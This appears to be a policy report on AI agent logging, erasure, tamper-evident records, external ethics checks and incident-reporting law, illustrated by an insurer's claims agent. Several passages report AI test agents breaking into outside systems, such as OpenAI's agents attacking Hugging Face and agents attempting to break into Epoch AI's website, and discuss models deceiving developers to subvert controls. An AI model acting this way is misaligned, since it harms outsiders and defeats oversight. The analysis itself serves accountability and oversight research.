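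On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as recently discovered anonymous chats and reports that the two sides had not yet discussed the privacy safeguards.

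In July, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that it had not violated a preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). As of 2 November 2026, the court had still not decided the main question, whether training on the articles was fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

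The exemption for zero data retention is the part of the case most relevant to a logging mandate. The court's order couldn't cover requests that OpenAI had never stored, but other users lost the protection of the 30-day deletion period as soon as the court intervened. A law that required the insurer to record everything would make zero retention impossible. A lawsuit could then expose the widow's records even if she, like most of the ChatGPT users, had no part in it.

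Courts don't grant every request for logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Wang refused to give OpenAI and Microsoft the user logs of the Times's own AI tool, finding them irrelevant and the request disproportionate. But what people tell an AI system may not be confidential. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a judge held that documents a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool were not legally privileged, even though he later shared them with his lawyer. One factor was that the tool's privacy policy allowed its provider to collect and use what he typed. Disclosure could also help the widow, whose lawyer would want to see any log entry in which a manager asked the insurer's agent how little she was likely to accept.

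### Erasing data from an append-only log

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have their personal data erased in several circumstances, including when the organisation no longer needs it. This right does not apply where a law requires the organisation to keep the data, or where somebody needs it for a legal claim. If the law required the insurer to keep its log for six months, the widow could not have a required entry erased after three. Her right to erasure would conflict with keeping the log intact once the six months ended, or earlier if the entry contained data that the law never required.

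Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the insurer can build the chain from the entries' hashes and store the text separately. It can then delete the widow's letter and keep only its 32-byte hash, though that hash may still be her personal data.

In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published guidelines on blockchains for consultation. Blockchains are the hardest case for erasure because many independent computers hold copies and nobody can make all of them delete an entry. The Board advises against putting personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles. It prefers designs that store the data elsewhere and put only something like a hash on the chain. When somebody exercises the right to erasure, what remains on the chain must be anonymous once the data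 stored elsewhere is deleted. The Board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and warns that if the designers made no provision for erasure, the whole blockchain may have to be deleted.

An insurer that keeps its own log can delete old entries more easily. It could start a new chain each month, delete the whole month when its retention period ended, and keep only the final checkpoint. This would not let it erase a single entry on request before the period ended.

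Recording less avoids the problem altogether, and it is the only remedy that also works against a later court order. The insurer could log the amount, the verdict and the agent's version but leave out the letters and documents. Investigators would then struggle to find out why the agent made a low offer. As a compromise, an outside body could choose 1% of claims at random for full recording. That would be enough to study how the agent usually behaves, but there would be a 99% chance that the widow's claim was not fully recorded.

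### Why a plain hash hides nothing

Suppose the log contains the SHA-256 hash of the widow's nine-digit identity number instead of the number itself. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, but a computer can hash all one billion possible numbers and find the one that matches. At a billion hashes a second, this takes one second, and a high-end gaming graphics card is roughly 20 times faster.

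In 2014, New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips, after hashing the drivers' licence numbers and the cabs' identification numbers. A software developer, Vijay Pandurangan, hashed every possible number within minutes and recovered the originals. The contents of a hashed standard letter can be guessed in the same way. Someone who knows the insurer's template and the customer's details can find the exact amount of an offer of up to 20,000 euros by trying at most 2 million amounts, one for each cent.

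The solution is for the insurer to generate a secret random 128-bit value *r* for each entry, join it to the identity number *x*, and store H(*r*, *x*), where H is the hash function. To test even one suspected identity number, an attacker would have to try up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values of *r*, which would take about 10²² years at a billion values a second. The insurer can still prove what the entry contains by giving *r* and *x* to an auditor, who can check them with a single hash.

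The protection lasts only as long as the random values stay secret. If a thief steals them along with the hashes, he needs up to a second to find the number behind each entry, or up to about 28 hours for a day's 100,000 entries. If the insurer had used the same secret value throughout, the thief could hash the billion numbers once and look up every entry. Because the value changes each time, the widow's number also produces a different hash in each entry. Outsiders therefore can't link her entries, and an auditor can do so only with the insurer's help.

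The hash may still be personal data. As long as the insurer has *r* and *x*, it knows whose number the hash represents. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data like this is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. That depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the person. The hash could therefore be personal data for the insurer but not for a witness that holds nothing else. If the insurer destroys every copy of *r* and *x*, the hash alone should no longer identify anyone. But the entry may still identify the widow if it also includes her street and the date of her husband's death.

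### Destroying keys and dividing them

Investigators often need to read an entry, which they can't do if the log holds only hashes. The insurer could instead encrypt the entries for each claim with a separate key and build the hash chain over the encrypted text. To erase a claim, it would destroy that claim's key. The encrypted text would stay in place and the chain would still verify, but nobody could read the entries. The keys for a year's 912,500 claims would take up only about 29 megabytes.

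Deleting the key erases the data only if every copy of the key is gone, including those in backups, and nobody has kept a decrypted copy of the data. Someone may also find a weakness in the encryption decades later. The Board's guidelines treat encrypted personal data as still personal. The times and sizes of the entries also stay visible, so a reader could see that a claim took eight months and involved 60 letters.

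The insurer could also destroy keys to conceal wrongdoing. If it destroyed the widow's key on the day she complained, the chain would still verify, and the insurer could say it was protecting her privacy. A law would have to forbid destroying keys during a dispute and require a record of every key destroyed. A court could also order the insurer to preserve the keys, as Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats.

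Dividing each key among several parties reduces the insurer's control. Using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the insurer, the regulator and a consumer organisation could each hold a share, and any two shares could rebuild the key. One share alone would reveal nothing. A thief would have to steal two shares, and the insurer could not make the entries unreadable by destroying its own. However, erasing the widow's data would require at least two holders to destroy their shares, and a court could still order two of them to rebuild the key. The method also can't stop the insurer from secretly keeping the readable text, because its gateway wrote the entry.

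### Checking a letter without handing it over

None of these measures hides the letter from the verifier, which has to read it to check it. Running a copy of the verifier on the insurer's premises would keep the letter with the insurer, but it brings back the risks that the insurer will alter the verifier or send it unlimited trial requests.

Secure hardware could prevent the alteration. Some processors can encrypt part of a computer's memory so that even its administrator can't read it. When the verifier's software starts there, the processor hashes the software and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The gateway checks that the hash matches that of the published version, then encrypts the letter so that only that software can open it. The software returns a signed verdict and keeps no copy of the letter. Apple has used a similar design since 2024 for AI requests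 that its devices send to its data centres.

Running a language model in protected memory slows it modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models run this way. Throughput, the amount of text processed per second, fell by 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 chips and by less than 10% on ordinary processors, where delays also grew by up to 20%. If each check takes 0.3 seconds, a 20% increase would add 2.4 seconds to a claim with 40 checks.

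Physical attacks are the main weakness. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could use them to make unprotected software look protected. The manufacturers do not design these products to withstand physical tampering. If the insurer keeps the machine in its offices, it is best placed to attack it and could forge an "allow" for the widow's letter. A verifier that housed the machine could read the letter. The machine would be safer in a data centre that neither controls, though both would then have to trust the data centre's owner.

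Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the insurer runs the check itself and produces a short file showing that a particular program, applied to the letter whose hash is in the log, returned "allow". Anyone can verify the file without seeing the letter. This is already practical for simple rules. For example, if an independent assessor signs a commitment to the damage figure, the insurer can prove in a fraction of a second that its offer is at least 90% of that figure without revealing either amount.

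Proving a language model's run is much harder. *zkGPT* (2025) reports proving a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds. At that speed, proving every action would add almost 17 minutes to each claim, and GPT-2 is far too weak to judge the widow's letter. For a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, *zkPyTorch* (2025) reports about 150 seconds per token on one processor core, and a claims file can contain thousands of tokens. These times have been falling quickly. The insurer could send the letter first and produce the proof overnight, but the proof would then be evidence for a later audit and could not stop a bad letter.

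Even if the insurer could produce the proof instantly, the proof would not show that the insurer had put the assessor's report in the file. The insurer would also need a copy of the model to produce the proof, so it could still test as many letters as it liked.

### Records that help the customer

Supporters of logging reply that the widow has interests besides privacy. If the agent first drafted an offer of 20,000 euros and then halved it after learning that she needed money quickly, the log may be her only way to find out. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action by an agent to a human and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow both and keep the agent within the authority the human gave it.

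European law already gives people a right to some of this information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check, and the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An insurer can hardly give such an explanation if it kept no record of what its agent did. Deleting records quickly can therefore harm the person it is supposed to protect, and an insurer facing complaints has its own reasons to favour quick deletion.

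This is a good argument for keeping the entries that concern a decision and showing them to the customer, but it doesn't justify keeping her daughter's medical history. It also supports only the log, not the external check. The widow can contest the offer without the verifier keeping her letter, as long as the verifier signs a verdict that includes the letter's hash.

The insurer could also print the entry number and the random value *r* on the widow's letter. If it later deleted its own copy, she could still prove what it had offered her by hashing *r* together with the text of her letter and showing that the result matched the hash in the log.

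## What the law already requires, and whether to compel more

The EU will soon require some AI systems to keep logs, and three American states have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful AI models report serious incidents. None of these laws expressly requires tamper-evident logs or makes an AI agent wait for an outside ethics verdict before each action. Probably none of them would cover the insurer's claims agent.

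### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

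Providers and operators must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets out the provider's duty, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's. Financial institutions store these logs with the records that financial law already requires them to keep. Six months is short for a slow insurance claim. If a customer waited eight months for her money and the insurer deleted each entry after six, the entries from the first two months would be gone by the time she was paid.

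Each duty covers only logs the company controls. If an outside hosting company held the only copy of the insurer's log, the insurer could argue that it had no log to keep.

The insurer's agent is probably not a high-risk system. In insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but it doesn't mention deciding what to pay on a claim. The Act therefore probably wouldn't require logs from the agent that halved the widow's settlement, though it would require them from software that prices life policies.

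Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. Without that requirement, courts may trust an alterable log more than they should. British courts convicted sub-postmasters on the strength of records that Fujitsu's staff could change. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is developing a tool that signs log entries, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone can alter it unnoticed. That goes too far, since the courts in those cases relied on alterable records. Article 15 of the Act does require high-risk systems to resist interference by unauthorised third parties, but this doesn't cover an insurer that edits its own log.

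### What the draft standards may add

Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. A company that follows a European standard written for the AI Act can be presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers.

Two logging standards are in preparation, one international and one European. Smith (2026) writes in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. A vote on the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging* (2025), ended in February 2026. By June it had reached the final-draft stage, while the European draft, prEN 18229-1, was still at the stage where national standards bodies comment.

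The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a clause headed "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". The clause takes up less than a page, compared with about three pages on biometric systems. That is enough to require protection in general terms, but hardly enough to specify checkpoints, witnesses and how often the operator must contact them. Some of that detail could come from ISO/IEC 24970, which the draft incorporates by reference. The wording will also matter, because a ban on "unauthorised" changes, for example, would not stop an insurer from authorising its own administrator to make them.

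Late standards and late national arrangements made complying with the AI Act more burdensome than expected, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply in August 2026.

### Where the law already requires outside approval

The AI Act comes closest to an external check in its rules for police. Under Article 26(10), police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect's face must ask a court or an administrative authority for permission, beforehand or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They don't need permission when first identifying a suspect from objective facts tied to the offence. For live face recognition in public places, Article 5 requires permission in advance except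 in urgent cases.

A judge who approves a search doesn't approve each match the software finds, and applies the law rather than a broader ethical standard. Searches are also few enough for a person to consider each one. But permission is required because the police have an interest in searching and the person in the footage usually doesn't know about the search, and that reason is relevant to the widow.

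European data protection law gives an insurer's customers weaker protection. If software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can generally ask for a human to review it afterward, but the reviewer can be the insurer's own employee. The American market access rule requires a check before every stock order but leaves the broker in control of that check.

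### American laws on incidents and audits

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Some general laws apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to give notice of certain leaks of personal data.

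California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models, the most advanced general AI models, to report certain safety incidents to the state (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety standards.

The threshold for a report is high. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

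Arnold and Llerena apply these conditions to the attack on Hugging Face and doubt that it meets all of them. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means they had. OpenAI hadn't designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, but nobody was injured, and the link to a future catastrophe is weak. California officials later said that the attack fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive without investigating, so the laws make reporting depend on a fact that the report should help to establish.

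OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the largest general-purpose models. Signatories agree to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to keep the documentation for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. But GovAI notes that the EU's regime doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

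### The evidence that developers need not keep

LaRoche's main criticism is that the three state laws require a report without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. According to Arnold and Llerena, the report needs little more than the date and a short summary. A developer could file it on time and still let the agents' transcripts expire on their usual schedule. A date and a summary would not have been enough for Wijk and colleagues to establish why OpenAI's agents attacked.

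Operators may also struggle to get evidence from their suppliers. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article on responding to attacks on AI models, warns that ordinary system logs may hold no reliable record of an attack and that the supplier's contract may not oblige it to help investigators. If someone had tampered with the model behind the claims agent, the insurer might have to answer to its customers without any right to see its supplier's records.

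GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. It also wants developers to report near misses and incidents during testing and internal use, and independent investigations of the most serious cases. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests trying *safe harbours*, which protect a company from some of the legal consequences of what it discloses.

Auditors also can only examine the evidence a developer has kept. Illinois requires annual independent audits of the largest developers. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, the voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which began as a proposal for a state register of AI auditors.

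Congress has considered broader measures. CNA describes a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to escape human oversight. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, in the commentator's newsletter AI Central, reports that senators were drafting a "duty of care" that would require frontier developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks and submit them for federal assessment. Both measures are aimed at companies that build models. If an insurer used a model to underpay its customers, that would be a matter for insurance and consumer law.

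### What companies have offered voluntarily

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

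The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) deals more directly with records. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a first draft in August, written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses confidentially, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and publish guidance. The announcement puts learning ahead of blame or enforcement.

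Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any case in which an AI system got into someone else's system without permission, regardless of what the system or its operator believed or intended. That rule would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Members would send a confidential first report within four business days and an update on repairs within 90 days. They would also preserve the agent's prompts, action records and permissions, which is more than the state laws require.

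An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation safety reporting system, and compared the software that surrounds an agent to a flight recorder. In American aviation, reporting to NASA's system is voluntary, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Flight recorders, however, are compulsory on airliners, because investigators can't rely on airlines choosing to install them. SAFE adopts voluntary reporting without its main incentive, since Axios notes that the draft contains no safe harbour. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly distinguishes voluntary information sharing from formal incident reporting.

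### Three premises behind compulsion

People who want the law to require logs or checks can argue that the harm falls on outsiders, that companies have reasons not to record evidence against themselves, and that careful companies lose business to careless ones.

The first premise holds for only some of an AI agent's errors. The insurer will pay for protection against fraud without a law, so the premise applies mainly to the 20 wrongs a day against its customers. Hugging Face was even more clearly an outsider, because it had no part in the test that led to the attack.

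German tax law offers good evidence for the second premise, that businesses can't be trusted with records that might cost them money. German shops and restaurants used to evade tax by deleting sales from their electronic tills. Since 2020, the law has required these tills to use a certified security module that signs each transaction. The customer gets a receipt, which a tax inspector can compare with the till's record. Like any log, though, the record omits whatever is never entered, so a waiter can still take cash without recording the sale.

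AI companies have similar incentives. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only what their risk assessments find, they can avoid reporting by assessing less. They add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

Some companies publish their own failures. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into the website of the research group Epoch AI. Both organisations published reports, though no regulator had asked for them. Neely argues that each behaved well because it knew the other would publish. He concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open and that two reports are weak evidence. The widow couldn't put the insurer under the same pressure, because she has only one letter and the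 insurer has all the records. Companies also keep many records for their own purposes, so the premise is strongest for records that mainly help the other side, such as a manager's instruction to offer low settlements.

The third premise depends on how much being careful costs. At one cent per request, checking all 40 actions costs the insurer 40 cents a claim. If the twelve people who review refusals cost 60,000 euros each a year, they add about 80 cents. If each of the 20 daily wrongs saves the insurer 500 euros, together they save it 10,000 euros a day, or 4 euros a claim. A scrupulous insurer would therefore give up much more by treating customers fairly than by paying for the check. Customers rarely know how an insurer will treat them until they make a claim, so a careless rival could use those 4 euros to offer lower prices. Tamper-evident logging puts a careful company at much less of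 a disadvantage. By the lower earlier estimate, outside checkpoints cost about a tenth of a cent per claim. The larger cost is the risk of losing a lawsuit because of what the log contains.

### Who supports compulsion

LawAI, a legal research institute, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate. The Future of Life Institute has recommended licences, audits and monitoring after release for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and would require developers to prove that a system is fit for release. AI Central reports that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026 and dropped its opposition to four California bills.

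AI Central is suspicious of that support. It argues that large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than developers who release their models for anyone to download, so new rules would protect the companies that lobby for them. OpenAI's support is weak evidence either way, because it fits both this explanation and the third premise, since a careful company has good reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules.

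Neely thinks regulation should come later and codify what companies and their insurers have found to work. All these arguments are about reports, audits and licences for developers, so someone could accept all of LawAI's recommendations and still oppose requiring an AI system to get an ethics verdict before each action.

### Cost, evasion and liability

Fixed costs would burden small companies most. If connecting to a verifier and documenting compliance costs 50,000 euros a year, that is about five cents a claim for the insurer in the example, but 50 euros a claim for a company that handles 1,000 claims a year. A legislature could exempt companies below a revenue threshold, as the American laws do for some duties. It would be better to exempt minor actions instead, because a small insurer can ruin a customer as easily as a large one, and to make the software's provider build the logging once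 for all its customers. The German till rule suggests that this is practical, since small restaurants buy a certified module and don't have to understand its cryptography.

Evasion is a harder problem, because anyone can download a capable model, run it on a private computer and never contact a verifier. The fraudster who forged the garage's email would certainly do this. A mandate can't stop him, though it could still bind businesses that risk losing a licence. Banks could help by refusing large automated payments that arrive without a signed verdict, if they could tell that software had started the payment. But they couldn't block the insurer's letter to the widow, because sending it doesn't involve a bank.

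The insurer has an easier way to avoid the check. A claims handler could paste the widow's file into a private chatbot and enter its answer in the claims system as her own decision, so the records would show no action by an AI agent. A law could close this gap by requiring the check for any settlement offer below a certain level, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The rule would then be fairer as well as harder to avoid, because a low offer does the widow the same harm whoever wrote it. It would also regulate insurance settlements in general rather than AI specifically.

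If an operator can use an "allow" as a defence in court, a mandate could leave customers worse off. The US Supreme Court has reached different results on whether federal approval of a product bars claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's claims about the design and labelling. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it upheld an award to a musician who had lost her forearm after an injection, although the federal regulator had approved the drug's label. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage.

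A statute can provide that a verdict never excuses the operator. The insurer might then see no reason to pay for a verdict that gives it no protection. One answer is to let a court consider the verdict as evidence of care, but only if the log shows that the insurer sent the verifier the full file. This would give the insurer a reason to send the assessor's report. But when the verifier wrongly approved an unfair offer, some customers would lose cases they might otherwise have won.

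### Box-ticking and immature technology

Companies can comply with a rule on paper without changing what they do. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds this happening with the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Teams produce an organisational chart, when the useful evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to intervene and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. An operator could also comply with an ethics-check requirement only on paper, by sending the verifier requests with too little detail to reveal a problem.

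Regulators can test results instead of relying only on paperwork that the company prepares for them. An inspector could pose as a customer, file a claim, and later ask for proof that the letter she received is in the log. This works well for logs because the letter is either there or it isn't. It works less well for ethics verdicts because the inspector first has to decide which letters should fail the check.

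Technology may also change faster than the law. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, observe that by July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI "incident". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting early can entrench bad rules but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. The report supports SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, by letting companies design their own safeguards and giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

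In 1997, the SEC allowed American stockbrokers to keep records electronically, provided that nobody could rewrite or erase the stored copy. Brokers later complained that this tied them to outdated equipment, but only in 2022 did the SEC accept an alternative, a system that preserves the original whenever someone changes a record. This history shows that a law can compel protected records for decades without disaster, but that it should specify the result rather than the technology. For instance, a law could require an operator to prove to an outsider that an entry had not changed since a given checkpoint, and let the operator choose how.

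This objection is much stronger against the external check than against the log. Hash chains have existed since the early 1990s, and anyone can verify whether they work. A law can't define the result of an ethics check as precisely, because there is no agreed measure of a correct verdict. A legislature that wanted to try requiring the check anyway could limit the law to one industry and give it an expiry date, so that the next parliament would renew it only if the verifier's measured error rates justified doing so.

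### Liability, insurance and audits as alternatives

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause without the law having to specify safeguards, but it works only if victims can prove what happened. The insurer gains 10,000 euros if the widow accepts half of the 20,000 it owes her. If customers in her position have a chance *q* of discovering and proving the underpayment, the insurer profits on average unless it has to pay more than 10,000/*q* euros when it loses. At a 10% chance, that threshold is 100,000 euros, which few courts would award for an underpaid claim. If better records raised the chance to 50%, the threshold would fall to 20,000 euros, so liability and logs work better together than either does alone.

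Courts can put some of the missing pressure on software makers. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, a court can presume that software was defective if its maker fails to produce relevant evidence. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help the widow, whose loss is purely financial.

Leaving everything to the courts also has a disadvantage for people who use AI systems. Willems (2026), in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, suggests that a company unsure of its liability might block a whole category of useful requests to avoid defending individual failures. An insurer might stop its AI agent from discussing settlements, and customers would wait longer for a person to do it. A verifier's false alarms also block harmless actions, but a regulator can at least measure them.

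Liability insurers could require logs or checks before they agree to cover an AI system. Neely offers two precedents. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register to assess ships long before governments regulated them, and in 1894 American fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices. But those insurers had to pay when a ship sank or a building burned, so they wanted to know the real danger. A liability insurer pays only when someone makes a successful claim. If the widow never learns that she was owed 20,000 euros, the insurer pays nothing, so it has no reason to demand a log that might reveal her loss.

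Periodic audits are cheaper than checking each action and can reveal patterns across claims, but an annual audit finds a wrong an average of six months after it happens, and a quarterly audit about six weeks after. Auditors also need records they can trust, so legislators who relied on audits would still have to decide whether to require tamper-evident logs.

### Limiting a rule to consequential actions

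The law could require an external check for any decision with "legal or similarly significant" effects, a test already used in data protection law. The test is flexible, but the insurer would have to judge whether its own letter was significant. A rule that the gateway can apply automatically would be less open to dispute.

Suppose the law required a check whenever the insurer refused a claim or offered at least 1,000 euros less than the assessor's figure. This would cover the letter to the widow, which the earlier rule for final payments and refusals missed. If 600 letters and decisions a day met the test, including 15 of the insurer's 20 daily wrongs, a verifier with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate would stop about 14 of those wrongs and mistakenly refuse about six proper actions, so around 70% of its refusals would be right. Reviewing all the refusals at five minutes each would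 take one person less than two hours, compared with 91 hours if the verifier checked everything.

The insurer would still be responsible for catching fraud. The rule would exempt reading files, asking for photographs and paying claims in full, so most customers would notice no delay. Urgent cases could follow the police-search model, with the insurer paying any undisputed part of the claim at once and seeking a verdict on the rest within 48 hours.

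A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If the insurer took 50 euros off every claim, it would gain about 46 million euros a year without triggering any checks. Lowering the threshold would bring back the large number of requests and false alarms. The log doesn't need the same threshold, because recording an extra entry costs almost nothing and causes no noticeable delay. If the log covered every offer, an auditor could compare a few thousand of them with the assessors' figures and find the missing 50 euros.
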